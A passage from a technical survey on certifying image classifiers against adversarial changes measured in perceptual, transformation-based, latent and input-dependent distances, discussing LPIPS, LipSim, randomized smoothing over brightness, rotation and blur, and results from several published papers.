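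The nearest point on the boundary is usually a vector that no image can produce. The features at each position have a fixed length, so they lie on a sphere, and AlexNet's activations are never negative. Requiring the attacked features to satisfy both constraints increases the distance to the boundary. Finding the exact shortest distance under these constraints is a hard optimization problem, but Voráček and Hein derive a lower bound that requires a search over only one number. In their experiments, this bound certifies many more images than the flat-boundary formula alone. The bound is still conservative because many vectors that satisfy both constraints are not the features of any image.

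On CIFAR-10, the prototype classifier was right on 80.3% of clean images and had a certified accuracy of 40.5%. Voráček and Hein do not state the radius beside the certified figure, but it is very likely an LPIPS radius of 0.5, because they compare the figure with a 9.8% result from Laidlaw and colleagues at that radius. Their table compares the classifier with the network that gave the 9.8% result, and its figures other than certified accuracy are measurements under particular attacks.

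| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Network trained on LPIPS attacks | Nearest prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 71.6% | 80.3% |
| LPIPS attack | 9.8% | 70.3% |
| Certified in LPIPS | No certificate | 40.5% |
| l∞ attack, 8/255 per value | 28.7% | 0% |
| l2 attack, size 1 | 33.3% | 0% |

The prototype classifier does far better against the LPIPS attacker, and its certificate holds against every attack within the limit. But it fails completely when the attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels. Even a change of one level per value reduces its accuracy to 49%, and a change of two levels reduces it to 23%.

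Both results make sense given the features each classifier uses. The prototypes use the same AlexNet features that define the distance, so an attacker who cannot move those features far cannot change the prediction. The other network, a ResNet-50, computes its own features from the pixels, and a change that barely affects AlexNet's features may affect it strongly. The comparison in LPIPS therefore favours the prototypes.

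However, AlexNet has adversarial examples too. A faint pattern added to the pixels can change its activations drastically. The LPIPS distance is then large, and the altered image falls outside the certified region even though a person sees no difference. In the perceptual study, LPIPS agreed well with human judgements on average, but an attacker can search for images where the two disagree.

A certificate in a network's distance is only as meaningful as that distance. LPIPS can rate invisible changes as large, and it could also rate visible changes as small. If two images from different classes had nearly the same features, a certificate around one would force the classifier to misclassify the other. Voráček and Hein conclude that it remains open whether robustness in LPIPS leads to robustness against other attacks.

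### Smoothing the same features

Gaussian noise on φ(x) would certify an LPIPS radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). At p_A = 0.9, a radius of 0.5 requires σ = 0.39. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the five layers of AlexNet that LPIPS uses contain about 485,000 activations, so this noise has a typical length of 272. The feature vector has a length of √5, about 2.2. As with unit vectors, this comparison exaggerates the damage, but the base classifier would still have to learn from extremely noisy examples.

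With only two prototypes, the boundary is flat, and smoothing would give the same certificate as computing the distance to it directly. If φ(x) is at distance m from the boundary, Gaussian noise leaves it on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ), and the certified radius is m for every σ. The direct computation needs no sampling. Smoothing becomes useful when the base classifier is a deep network, because nobody can compute the distance to its boundary.

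The Gaussian radius is tight even for feature vectors on the sphere, as it was for unit vectors, so smoothing cannot easily benefit from the sphere constraint. Using the constraint would require noise that stays on the sphere at each position, such as the von Mises–Fisher noise described earlier, or more knowledge of the base classifier.

### Why pixel noise does not certify LPIPS

The l2 radius certified by ordinary Gaussian smoothing on the pixels cannot be converted into an LPIPS radius if two different images can have the same features, and neural networks do not prevent this.

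Such collisions can arise in AlexNet. In its common modern version, the first layer turns the 150,528 values of a colour photograph into 193,600 activations and sets all negative ones to zero. If more than 22% of the activations are zero, fewer than 150,528 nonzero ones remain. Each of these is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. Because there are fewer sums than pixel values, some pattern of pixel changes leaves every sum the same. A small enough change of this kind also keeps the zero activations at zero. The later layers receive only the first layer's output, so none of the features change, and the LPIPS distance between the two images is exactly zero even though their l2 distance is not.

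A pair of different images with the same feature vector rules out the conversion. Gaussian noise on the pixels also gives the two images different smoothing distributions, so ψ(0) cannot be zero. A small positive ψ(0) could account for the difference if every such pair were very close in l2, but no known property of these networks ensures that. Adding the noise to the features avoids the problem because both images then have the same smoothing distribution.

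A classifier can use both pixels and features if the attacker has to respect limits on both. Suppose it receives the pixels with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ₁ and the features with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ₂. The answer then stays the same for every x' that satisfies

‖x − x'‖₂²/σ₁² + d(x, x')²/σ₂² < Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

This follows from dividing each part by its noise level and applying the standard certificate to the combined vector. It gives no guarantee against an attacker who is limited only in LPIPS.

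### Making the distance itself stable

The prototype classifier failed against pixel attacks because an invisible change to an image could inflate the distance it used. Earlier attempts to make LPIPS more robust include averaging it over random transformations of the images, adding filters that reduce its sensitivity to one-pixel shifts, and training it on adversarial examples. Ghazanfari and colleagues point out that none of these methods comes with a proof of robustness.

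Their own metric, LipSim, does. Its guarantee concerns the metric and not a classifier that uses it. If f is LipSim's embedding network, d is the cosine distance between embeddings, and an attacker adds δ to one of two images, then

|d(x₁ + δ, x₂) − d(x₁, x₂)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

Both embeddings have length 1, so the cosine distance changes by at most the distance that the attacked image's embedding moves. The network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that embedding moves no further than the image does.

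Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained LipSim to imitate the embeddings of DreamSim, the more accurate but unprotected metric. They then trained it on NIGHT, a dataset in which people judged which of two images looks more like a reference image. The score is the share of cases where the metric matches the human choice.

| l2 size of attack on the reference image | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
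| No attack | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |

In a separate test on 500 ImageNet images, attacks of l2 size 1 produced an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 between an image and its altered copy.

LipSim can also certify individual choices of which of two candidate images is closer to a reference image. If its distances from the reference to the two candidates differ by M, an attack on the reference cannot reverse the choice unless its l2 norm exceeds M divided by the distance between the candidates' embeddings. For example, if the two distances differ by 0.1 and the embeddings are 0.5 apart, the certified radius is 0.2.

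A version trained for larger margins agreed with people on 82.9% of clean cases. Its certified scores were 66.4% at an l2 radius of 0.14, 44.9% at 0.28 and 23.5% at 0.42. The certificates guarantee much less robustness than the attacks suggest. The version in the table had a certified score of 11.2% at a radius of 0.42 but scored 82.9% under attacks of size 0.5.

Features of this kind would also fix the main weakness of a perceptual certificate. Suppose a classifier takes LipSim embeddings with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25 as input. At p_A = 0.9, its certified radius between embeddings is 0.32, which is a cosine distance of 0.051. A pixel change never moves the embedding by more than the change's own l2 size, so the same certificate covers every pixel change of l2 size up to 0.32. It also covers larger pixel changes that move the embedding by less than 0.32. However, the metric is less accurate,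 as the first row of the table shows.

Image quality metrics have similar certificates. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) covers blind metrics, which score an image without comparing it to an original. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and uses the median of the resulting scores. By the Gaussian bound, an attack of l2 size σ/4 keeps this median between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the clean image's noisy scores.

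*FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025) adds the noise to the features instead, so the image stays intact and the main network runs only once per image. Its reported correlation with human quality scores is up to 30.9% higher than that of earlier certified defences.

They express the guarantee in pixel changes using the largest singular value of the network's Jacobian, which is the greatest factor by which the network stretches a tiny pixel change when mapping it to features. This factor can vary between images, so a guarantee for a whole l2 ball needs a bound that holds throughout the ball. LipSim's design ensures such a bound for every image.

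### SSIM

SSIM, the structural similarity index, is an older measure that uses no neural network. It compares small patches of two images and multiplies two factors. For patches with average brightness μ and μ', one factor is

(2μμ' + C₁) / (μ² + μ'² + C₁),

where C₁ is a small constant. The other compares the patterns that remain after subtracting the averages. Identical patches score 1, so 1 − SSIM can serve as a distance.

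This distance is symmetric and is zero only for identical patches, but it violates the triangle inequality. With the usual constant, plain grey patches of brightness 0.4 and 0.6 are 0.077 apart, but their distances to a patch of brightness 0.5 add up to only 0.041. As with squared LPIPS, this happens because the differences are squared. Each factor is 1 minus a squared difference divided by another term.

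That other term depends on both patches, so 1 − SSIM is not simply the distance between two feature vectors, and adding noise to the features does not directly give a certificate. An l2 certificate can be converted into one for 1 − SSIM, though not into one for cosine distance, TVD or LPIPS. If 1 − SSIM is at most c on average over patches that tile the image, the mean squared change in pixel value is at most about 2.5c. But the resulting radius is tiny. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, an l2 radius of 0.641 guarantees robustness only up to c = 0.000001.

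### Published experiments with noise on features

*Feature-Space Smoothing* sounds like the method described here, but its noise is on the pixels. Let S be the average of (1 + cosine)/2 between the features of noisy copies and those of the clean image. After an attack of l2 size ε, the cosine between the smoothed features and the original ones is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1.

The paper measures how large an attack can be before this bound falls below 0.5. With σ = 0.5, this radius averaged 0.10 for CLIP and rose to 0.46 after the authors added a denoising network before the encoder and a small correcting network after it. Real attacks had much less effect than the certificate allows. Even at an l2 size of 2, the cosine stayed above 0.5 for 98% of the test images.

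A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which would be far too large a change for many tasks. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with the correct caption and 0.25 with a rival caption, and the two captions have a cosine of 0.8 with each other. By the paper's formula for retrieval, the correct caption is guaranteed to rank higher only while the cosine between the clean and attacked image features is above 0.997. Certifying that choice requires features that hardly change under the noise.

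The closest match to noise on φ(x) comes from Niazi and colleagues. Besides the CLIP retrieval test, they ran an ImageNet classifier on "concept" features, each of which measures how strongly one recognizable concept appears in the image. They added Gaussian noise with the same σ to every feature and did not retrain the classifier. Certified accuracy was 67.1% at σ = 0.02, 64.0% at 0.05, 45.8% at 0.1 and zero at 0.5. These figures count any certificate with a positive radius. Each certificate used 100 noisy copies, which limits the radius to at most 1.5σ, or 0.15 at σ = 0.1.

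This experiment certifies a distance between concept features but, like the prototype classifier, does not show how small a pixel change could move the features outside the certified region. With noise shaped to the data, certified accuracy was still 63.8% at a nominal σ of 0.5.

No published smoothing certificate appears to cover attackers limited by TVD, LPIPS or DreamSim distance, although such work may exist under another name. The only certified accuracies for LPIPS seem to be those Voráček and Hein reported in 2022. The missing experiment is to train a deep classifier on noisy perceptual features and test it against both LPIPS and pixel attacks.

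## Distances measured by the size of a transformation

Shifting a sharp edge by one pixel causes a large change in l2 distance, angle and TVD, but one number, the size of the shift, describes the change completely. One number also completely describes how much a photograph is brightened or rotated. In each case, that number can serve as the distance.

Let T(x, θ) be the image that results from applying a transformation with parameter θ to x, where θ = 0 changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues define the distance from x to x' as the size of the smallest parameter that turns x into x':

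d(x, x') = min{‖θ‖ : T(x, θ) = x'}.

If no parameter θ transforms one input into the other, the distance is infinite. When θ is the number of pixels an image is shifted sideways, the earlier black-and-white image and its shifted copy are at distance 1.

### Noise on the parameter

This distance is easy to certify when the parameters of successive transformations add up:

T(T(x, θ₁), θ₂) = T(x, θ₁ + θ₂).

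Kumar and colleagues call this property additive composability. The smoothed classifier draws random parameters δ from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, applies each one to its input, and takes a vote. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix x and treat the base classifier's answer as a function of the parameter alone, F(θ) = f(T(x, θ)).
2. Suppose the attacker submits x' = T(x, θ). A noisy copy of x' is T(x', δ) = T(x, θ + δ), so the base classifier's answer on that copy is F(θ + δ).
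3. Smoothing f at x' is therefore the same as adding ordinary Gaussian noise to the input of F at θ. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to F and certifies every θ shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For brightness, T(x, b) = x + b adds the same amount to every pixel value. With σ = 0.3 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.384, or 98 of the 255 grey levels. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a change of that size has an l2 length of 149, more than 230 times the radius of 0.641 in the first example. The noise does little damage because each noisy copy uses a single random number, which only makes the photograph lighter or darker.

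However, the certified images form only a short line segment in a space of 150,528 dimensions. If an attacker brightens the photograph and then changes one pixel by one more grey level, the result is at infinite distance from the original. A defender can cover both kinds of change by also adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to the pixels. The certificate then holds for a brightness change b combined with a pixel change δ whenever b²/σ² + ‖δ‖₂²/s² is less than Φ⁻¹(p_A)².

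Clipping causes another problem. Image files cannot store values above 1, so brightening a pixel of 0.9 by 0.3 gives 1, and then darkening it by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. Applying two changes in turn is no longer the same as adding their parameters, and the proof covers only changes that keep pixel values within the range.

### Colour, hue and saturation

Kumar and colleagues avoid clipping by rescaling the image. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then divides every value by the largest one in the image.

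The transformations still compose despite the division, because the first division scales all three channels by the same factor, which cancels in the second. If an image's largest red, green and blue values are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, doubling red and rescaling gives 1, 0.4 and 0.25. Multiplying green by four and rescaling again gives 0.625, 1 and 0.156. Making both changes at once gives 2, 3.2 and 0.5, and dividing by 3.2 gives the same final values.

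The distance is the length of the shortest parameter that produces a given change. Adding the same amount to all three entries of a parameter has no effect after rescaling, so the shortest parameter is the one whose entries average zero. Doubling red alone therefore corresponds to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which has length 0.82, instead of (1, 0, 0), which has length 1.

The experiments certified the average accuracy of a randomized classifier on CIFAR-10 when the whole dataset shifts, so the distances below are averages over images. For colour shifts, one model used Gaussian noise with σ = 10. By the TV bound, an average shift of 1 lowers its accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

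Noise with σ = 10 removes most of the colour information. The largest of three such random exponents exceeds the next by 8.5 on average, a factor of about 360 in intensity, so often only one channel remains visible after rescaling. Kumar and colleagues also tried the extreme version, which keeps one random channel, scales its maximum to 1 and sets the other two to zero. No colour shift can change the distribution of the result, so the certified accuracy of 87.1% holds for shifts of any size.

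Random hue rotations work the same way, and gave a certified accuracy of 87.9% when the training images also had hues rotated by up to 180 degrees. Both figures suggest that CIFAR-10 classes depend little on colour. The loss of accuracy would be greater for a task such as telling ripe fruit from unripe.

The transformation for saturation or brightness adds a constant to that value at every pixel and then rescales. A parameter of 1 doubles the mean before rescaling. For one model, both parameters were drawn uniformly from 0 to 12, so an average shift of 1, measured in l1, lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points. A parameter near 12 adds about 4,000 times the mean and leaves almost no contrast. In all three experiments, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of an undefended network under random shifts.

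### Parameters that multiply or interact

Some transformations compose by multiplying their parameters. Gamma correction, a standard way to lighten or darken an image, raises every pixel value to a power γ. Applying γ and then β gives the power γβ, and γ = 1 changes nothing. Since logarithms turn products into sums, Gaussian noise on log γ gives a certificate directly. In *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, Muravev and Petiushko (2021) ask whether other noise would work better.

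They draw the random γ from a Rayleigh distribution, which produces only positive values, scaled to have a median of 1. Suppose p_A = 0.9 and the attacker applies a power γ above 1. The worst base classifier returns A whenever the total power is below some threshold t. It returns A 90% of the time on the clean image, so t is the 90th percentile of the noise. The attack multiplies every draw by γ, so A's probability falls to one half when γ times the median reaches t. Since the median is 1, the attack succeeds only once γ reaches t.

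By the same argument in the other direction, the certified range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the noise, here from 0.39 to 1.82. Gaussian noise on log γ with the same standard deviation, 0.64, would certify powers from 0.44 to 2.27. The Rayleigh certificate therefore extends further below 1, where powers lighten the image, and less far above 1. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Rayleigh noise also did better than Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise for small powers.

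In these experiments, most of the robustness also came from training, and smoothing added the proof. A network trained on randomly gamma-corrected images was almost as robust when tested without smoothing as with it.

Contrast and brightness interact when both change. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, write the combined transformation as e^k(x + b), where k sets the contrast and b the brightness. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

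e^(k₁ + k₂) · (x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂).

Two successive changes to brightness and contrast equal a single change, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness change. Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some other parameter, subject to smoothness conditions.

The brightness noise has a different effective size at an input with altered contrast than at x. Li and colleagues bound how far this mismatch can lower p_A, then apply the Gaussian certificate. Suppose the contrast and brightness noise both have standard deviation 0.3, p_A is 0.9, and the attacker raises the contrast by 20%. The mismatch can lower p_A to 0.88. The certificate then covers brightness changes up to 0.25, compared with 0.384 when only brightness changes.

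Gaussian blur is additive if its parameter is the squared radius of the blur. This parameter cannot be negative, because blurring cannot sharpen an image. The distance from a sharp image to its blurred copy is therefore finite, while the distance from the copy to the sharp image is infinite. A certificate does not need a symmetric distance.

Exponential noise suits such one-sided parameters. With mean m, it gives a certified radius of m · log(1/(2(1 − p_A))), which is 1.61m at p_A = 0.9 and 3.91m at p_A = 0.99. For a parameter that can take either sign, Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would give radii of 1.28m and 2.33m at those values of p_A. Li and colleagues found that exponential noise was the best choice for blur.

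### Rotation, scaling and rounding

Rotation angles add up in geometry but not exactly on a grid of pixels, because a rotated pixel usually falls between grid points and software computes the new values by interpolating between neighbours. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two rotations by 15 degrees, which give a slightly different image from one rotation by 30 degrees. Step 2 of the proof then fails because T(x', δ) no longer equals T(x, θ + δ). Scaling has the same problem, and so does gamma correction once a file format rounds the results to 256 levels.

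Fischer and colleagues (2020) handle this error by smoothing twice, as Muravev and Petiushko describe. An inner classifier uses Gaussian noise on the pixels and has a certified l2 radius. An outer classifier applies random transformations and returns the class that the inner classifier predicts most often. If the l2 norm of the interpolation error is at most E and the inner radius is larger than E, the inner classifier predicts the same class for T(x', δ) and T(x, θ + δ). The outer certificate then holds as if the parameters added up exactly.

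This takes a lot of computation, because every outer draw needs a full set of inner draws. It also requires a reliable value for E. Muravev and Petiushko tested the method on rounding errors in CIFAR-10. For powers between 0.71 and 1.33, they estimated that the error stays below 0.22 in 90% of cases. They then subtracted the total chance of failure, about 0.11, from p_A. This lowers a p_A of 0.9 to 0.79 and shrinks the certified range from 0.39–1.82 to 0.58–1.50. They also cut off any part of the range outside the tested interval. They report a significant drop in certified accuracy compared with the idealized case.

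Li and colleagues avoid the outer vote. For rotations, their smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise only to the pixels, and the certificate covers a range of angles with many overlapping l2 balls:

1. Choose evenly spaced angles across the range, such as −30 to 30 degrees.
2. Rotate x by each of these angles and compute an l2 certificate for the rotated image. Every one must give the original class.
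3. Bound M, the largest l2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest of the chosen ones.
4. If M is smaller than the smallest certified radius, the class is the same at every angle in the range.

Step 3 has to cover infinitely many angles, so the method computes the distances on a much finer grid, without running the neural network, and uses a proven limit on how fast they can change between grid points. In a CIFAR-10 example with 556 angles and 200 finer steps between neighbouring angles, this calculation took less than two seconds. The classifier had to process only the 556 main angles instead of about 111,000.

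The certificate also covers some changes that are not exact rotations. If the smallest l2 radius is R, it covers any rotated image with a further pixel change of l2 norm less than R − M. This could include small differences between interpolation methods.

The next table gives the ImageNet results on 500 test images. The attack columns show measured accuracy under the stronger of two attacks designed for each classifier. The undefended network classified 74.4% of clean images correctly.

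| Transformation | Certified | Smoothed, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

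For brightness and blur, the certified accuracy is close to the measured accuracy and far above what the undefended network achieves. For rotation and scaling, smoothing helps little in practice. The classifier has to tolerate pixel noise as well as rotated images, which lowers its accuracy so much that the undefended network does about as well under rotation and better under scaling. Certification is also slow, taking roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds on ImageNet.

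These results were still a large advance in 2021. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues certified 63.6% of images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, compared with 22% for Fischer and colleagues' earlier method. On ImageNet, Fischer and colleagues' method certified 16%, and only against an attacker who picks angles at random.

Later work has mostly extended the range of transformations. *GSmooth* (2022) gives the same radius for additive transformations and aims to cover general ones too. It represents complicated transformations with an extra neural network. According to *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023), this approach does not scale to large datasets.

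Korzh and colleagues replace hand-derived formulas with a numerical calculation that works for any combination of resolvable transformations. They bound how fast the probability of class A can fall at each point along a path of parameters starting at zero, then add up the bounds to check whether the probability can reach one half. For Gaussian noise on an additive parameter, this gives the usual radius. A certificate can extend further in one direction than in another because the certified parameters don't have to form a ball.

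On ImageNet, they certified 69% of images for brightness changes of ±0.4, against 68% for the method from *TSS*. For translations of up to 56 pixels in each direction, they report 49% against 28%. However, that square lies within the 100-pixel circle for which *TSS* had certified 50%, so much of the gap for translations probably comes from the choice of noise and training.

Combinations of transformations are harder to certify. Korzh and colleagues certified 46% of images for translation with a small brightness change, but only 9% for a 25-pixel translation with a 20% contrast change. Under the combined noise, the correct class often received less than half of the votes. Their 99.9% confidence level covers the error from sampling these votes, but not the error in the numerical bounds, which they found to be small with enough sample points. The method cannot certify rotation or scaling, because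 neither is resolvable.

### Distance after the best alignment

A transformation distance limits how far an attacker can rotate an object. For some data, no rotation should matter at all. A laser scan of a chair is a list of points in space, and it shows the same chair whichever way the scanner was facing. The natural distance between two such point clouds is the l2 distance that remains after the best possible alignment:

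d(x, x') = min over all g of ‖g(x') − x‖₂,

where g ranges over a group of transformations, such as all rotations. Rotations preserve l2 distances, so this d is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. It is a pseudometric, because a point cloud is at distance zero from all its rotated copies.

Schuchardt and Günnemann certify this distance without new noise. Their base classifier is invariant to the transformations in the group, and so is the smoothed classifier, as explained earlier. If d(x, x') is less than the ordinary certified l2 radius, some transformation g in the group brings x' within that radius of x, so x' receives the same class as x.

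For translations, the best alignment subtracts the average movement of the points. Shifting 1,000 points by 0.1 in the same direction gives an l2 distance of 3.16 but an aligned distance of zero. For rotations, a standard matrix calculation finds the best alignment directly.

The difference was large in an experiment by Schuchardt and Günnemann, who turned MNIST digits into point clouds with an average l2 length of 10.67. Rotating a cloud of that length by two degrees moves it an l2 distance of 0.37, but with σ = 0.1 and 10,000 samples, no ordinary certificate can exceed about 0.32. They perturbed each cloud by 0.1 and then rotated it. The share of inputs with an ordinary certificate fell close to zero at two degrees, while the share with an aligned certificate stayed almost constant up to ten degrees.

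For translations, alignment already gives the best certificate that uses only p_A and the invariance. For rotations, a better one exists, because the worst base classifier in the Gaussian proof has a flat boundary, which a rotation-invariant classifier cannot have. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and a tiny point cloud of length 0.01, the better certificate covers changes up to 0.73, compared with about 0.4 for the ordinary Gaussian certificate. This advantage disappears when the cloud is large compared with the noise. In tests on real point clouds with added rotations, the better certificate certified no inputs beyond those alignment had certified.

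Full invariance can also hurt accuracy, since a digit classifier that ignores all rotations will struggle to tell a 6 from a 9. The designer has to know that every transformation in the group preserves the label, whereas a transformation distance can allow a rotation of 30 degrees and exclude one of 180.

For some tasks, transforming the input should transform the output in the same way. If a model predicts the force on each atom of a molecule, rotating the molecule should rotate the forces. *(Provable) Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) extends the definition to such models by applying the same alignment to the input and the output. A model is then robust if its predicted forces change little after the best rotation has been undone in both the molecule and the forces.

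### Changes that a generator can produce

There is no known formula for how fog changes a street scene or how lighting changes a face. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from pairs of original and altered images. They train a generator G that takes an image x and a short vector z, called the latent code, and returns an altered version of x. The threat model contains every image that G produces from x when z is inside a given l2 ball.

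The latent code z takes the place of θ, and smoothing over z for a fixed x certifies an l2 radius in the space of codes. A deployed classifier, however, receives only x' = G(x, z), without x or z. If it draws noisy copies G(x', δ), these need not match G(x, z + δ), because nothing guarantees that codes add when a trained generator is applied twice. The simple proof then no longer applies. Rotation has the same difficulty, but its error can be bounded from a geometric formula, and nobody has such a formula for a trained generator.

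Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, avoid this problem by generating the entire image from a code z. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to z before generating the image, and the distance between two images is the l2 distance between their codes. The usual radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) then holds exactly, however complicated the generator is.

They used these certificates to compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use those concepts to choose a class. On generated pictures of 200 bird species, the ordinary classifier generally had higher accuracy under smoothing and larger certified radii. On RIVAL-10, a set with ten easily separated classes, both models classified every tested input consistently, and their radii were nearly identical. With 1,000 noisy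 copies, no radius could exceed about 2.5σ, so the test could not distinguish between two models that almost never changed their answers.

Zhang and colleagues also certified robustness to changes in concepts. Their generator has an internal layer where they can switch individual concepts on or off, and the distance is the number of switched concepts. Switching a concept twice restores it, so two changes combine into another change of the same kind, as with additive parameters. The smoothed classifier switches each concept at random with probability ρ.

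Suppose ρ = 0.1 and p_A = 0.99. After the attacker switches one concept, class A still has a probability of at least 0.91. After two switches, the lower bound falls to 0.19, so the certified distance is one concept. A higher ρ can extend the certificate but makes the generated images harder to classify. Concept bottlenecks gave no consistent advantage under this distance either.

A small change to an image's code can still change what the image shows. On the bird images, random latent changes of size 0.3 altered an average of 2.1 of the 15 concepts, according to a separate classifier that reads the generator's concept layer. The ordinary classifier's prediction changed in 75% of cases. Some of the new predictions may have been correct, because the altered image may show a different species. A certificate over the same distance would then require the classifier to give two different species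 the same label.

All these guarantees cover only images that the generator can produce. A photograph that no code reproduces exactly is at infinite distance, even if it closely resembles a generated image. To use the certificate on a real photograph, a system would first have to find a code for it, and the proof does not cover errors in that search. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their claims to generated inputs and do not present latent certificates as a replacement for tests against pixel attacks.

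## Distances that change from one input to the next

Certificates for transformations and generators require someone to decide in advance which changes are harmless. Another approach is to work this out separately for each input and add more noise in directions where the input can vary safely. The certified region then has the same shape as the noise, so the distance differs from one input to the next.

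### From shaped noise to an ellipsoid

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which determines how much it varies in each direction. A change of coordinates makes this noise round, meaning equally strong in every direction:

1. Write the noise as Av, where v is a list of independent standard normal numbers and A is an invertible matrix with AAᵀ = Σ.
2. Write any other input as x' = x + Aw. Its noisy copies are then x + A(w + v).
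3. Treat the base classifier's answer as a function of w alone. Smoothing adds round noise to w, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers every w shorter than Φ⁻¹(p_A).
4. Change back to the original coordinates. The certificate covers every x' with √((x' − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x' − x)) < Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The certified region is an ellipsoid. In two dimensions, with p_A = 0.9 and noise with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1 along the two axes, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.641 along the first axis and 0.128 along the second. The largest l2 ball inside the ellipsoid has radius 0.128, so the axis with the least noise determines the l2 guarantee.

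If Σ is the same for every input, the square root in step 4 is the Mahalanobis distance, which is a metric. If each input has its own matrix Σ_x, the distance from x to x' uses the noise at x and the distance back uses the noise at x', so the two can differ. For example, if the inputs are single numbers, with σ = 0.5 at input 0 and σ = 0.1 at input 1, the distance from 0 to 1 is 2, but the distance from 1 to 0 is 10.

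A certificate can be valid despite this asymmetry. The more serious problem is that Step 2 of the derivation gives x' the same noise as x, whereas a classifier that chooses noise for each input would give x' different noise.

### Optimizing the noise for each input

Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) argue in *ANCER* that an l2 ball has to stop at the nearest decision boundary, although a network often has boundaries that close in only a few directions. For each test image, their method adjusts the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value to maximize the volume of the certified ellipsoid. The ellipsoid must also contain the best l2 ball that isotropic noise can certify.

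The reported gains are large even for l2 balls. ImageNet networks trained with Cohen and colleagues' method had a certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1.0 of 41% with fixed noise, 46% with isotropic noise optimized for each image, and 62% with ANCER.

Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting classifier is "not necessarily sound", because the optimization runs again for each input. They address this by storing earlier inputs and their certified regions, and in their experiments the classifier abstains whenever two regions overlap. The answer can then depend on the order in which inputs arrive, because the original image's certificate isn't yet stored if an attacked version arrives first. The running time also grows with the number of stored inputs.

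### How much the noise may change

*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann, 2021) shows that even a small change in the noise can invalidate a certificate, because the length of Gaussian noise is nearly constant in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an average length of 27.7, with a standard deviation of only 0.35.

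A 2% reduction in σ can change the smoothed classifier's prediction even when the image barely changes. Suppose the base classifier returns A when the noisy copy is more than 27.26 from x, and B otherwise. At x, where σ = 0.50, it returns A for 90% of noisy copies. At an almost identical input x' with σ = 0.49, the average noise length is 27.2 and the share of A falls to 39%, so the smoothed prediction changes from A to B.

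The worst-case base classifier has a flat boundary when the noise level σ is constant, but a spherical one when σ varies between inputs, because the length of the noise then reveals which input it came from. Súkeník and colleagues prove that when the top class has probability p_A = 0.9, no certificate can cover an x' whose σ is below 97.3% of the value at x for CIFAR-10, or below 99.7% for a 256 by 256 colour photograph. Raising p_A to 0.999 lowers these limits only to 95.3% and 99.4%.

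They also show how to obtain a valid certificate by choosing a noise level σ(x) whose logarithm changes by at most r per unit of l2 distance. At distance R from x, the noise level then lies between σ(x)e^(−rR) and σ(x)e^(rR). The certified radius is the largest R up to which A keeps its majority at both extremes.

σ may vary only slightly from one input to the next. The experiments used r = 0.01 and r = 0.02, which let σ change by about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a rate of 0.02 reduces the certified radius from 0.641 to about 0.50. At σ = 0.12, the reduction is under 2%.

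This agrees with their results, in which the method beat constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.5. Anderson and colleagues likewise found no notable improvement in certified accuracy over ordinary smoothing.

Súkeník and colleagues set σ(x) using the average l2 distance from x to its 20 nearest training images, assuming that isolated images lie far from a decision boundary. They suspect this fails because l2 distance does not reflect the content of images, and they suggest looking for a metric that does.

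The same objection applies to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022). Hong and Hong train a small network to set the mean and standard deviation of the noise for each pixel value. They report that the l2 radius at which 20% of ImageNet images remain certified rises from 1.92 to 3.73. But their theorem holds the mean and standard deviations fixed, and the network may output different ones for x'.

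Letting the network choose the mean is especially risky. In the extreme case, it could add a mean that turns every image it classifies as a dog into the same ideal picture of a dog. The vote would be nearly unanimous and the reported radius large, but the answer would depend entirely on the network's initial classification, which the certificate does not protect.

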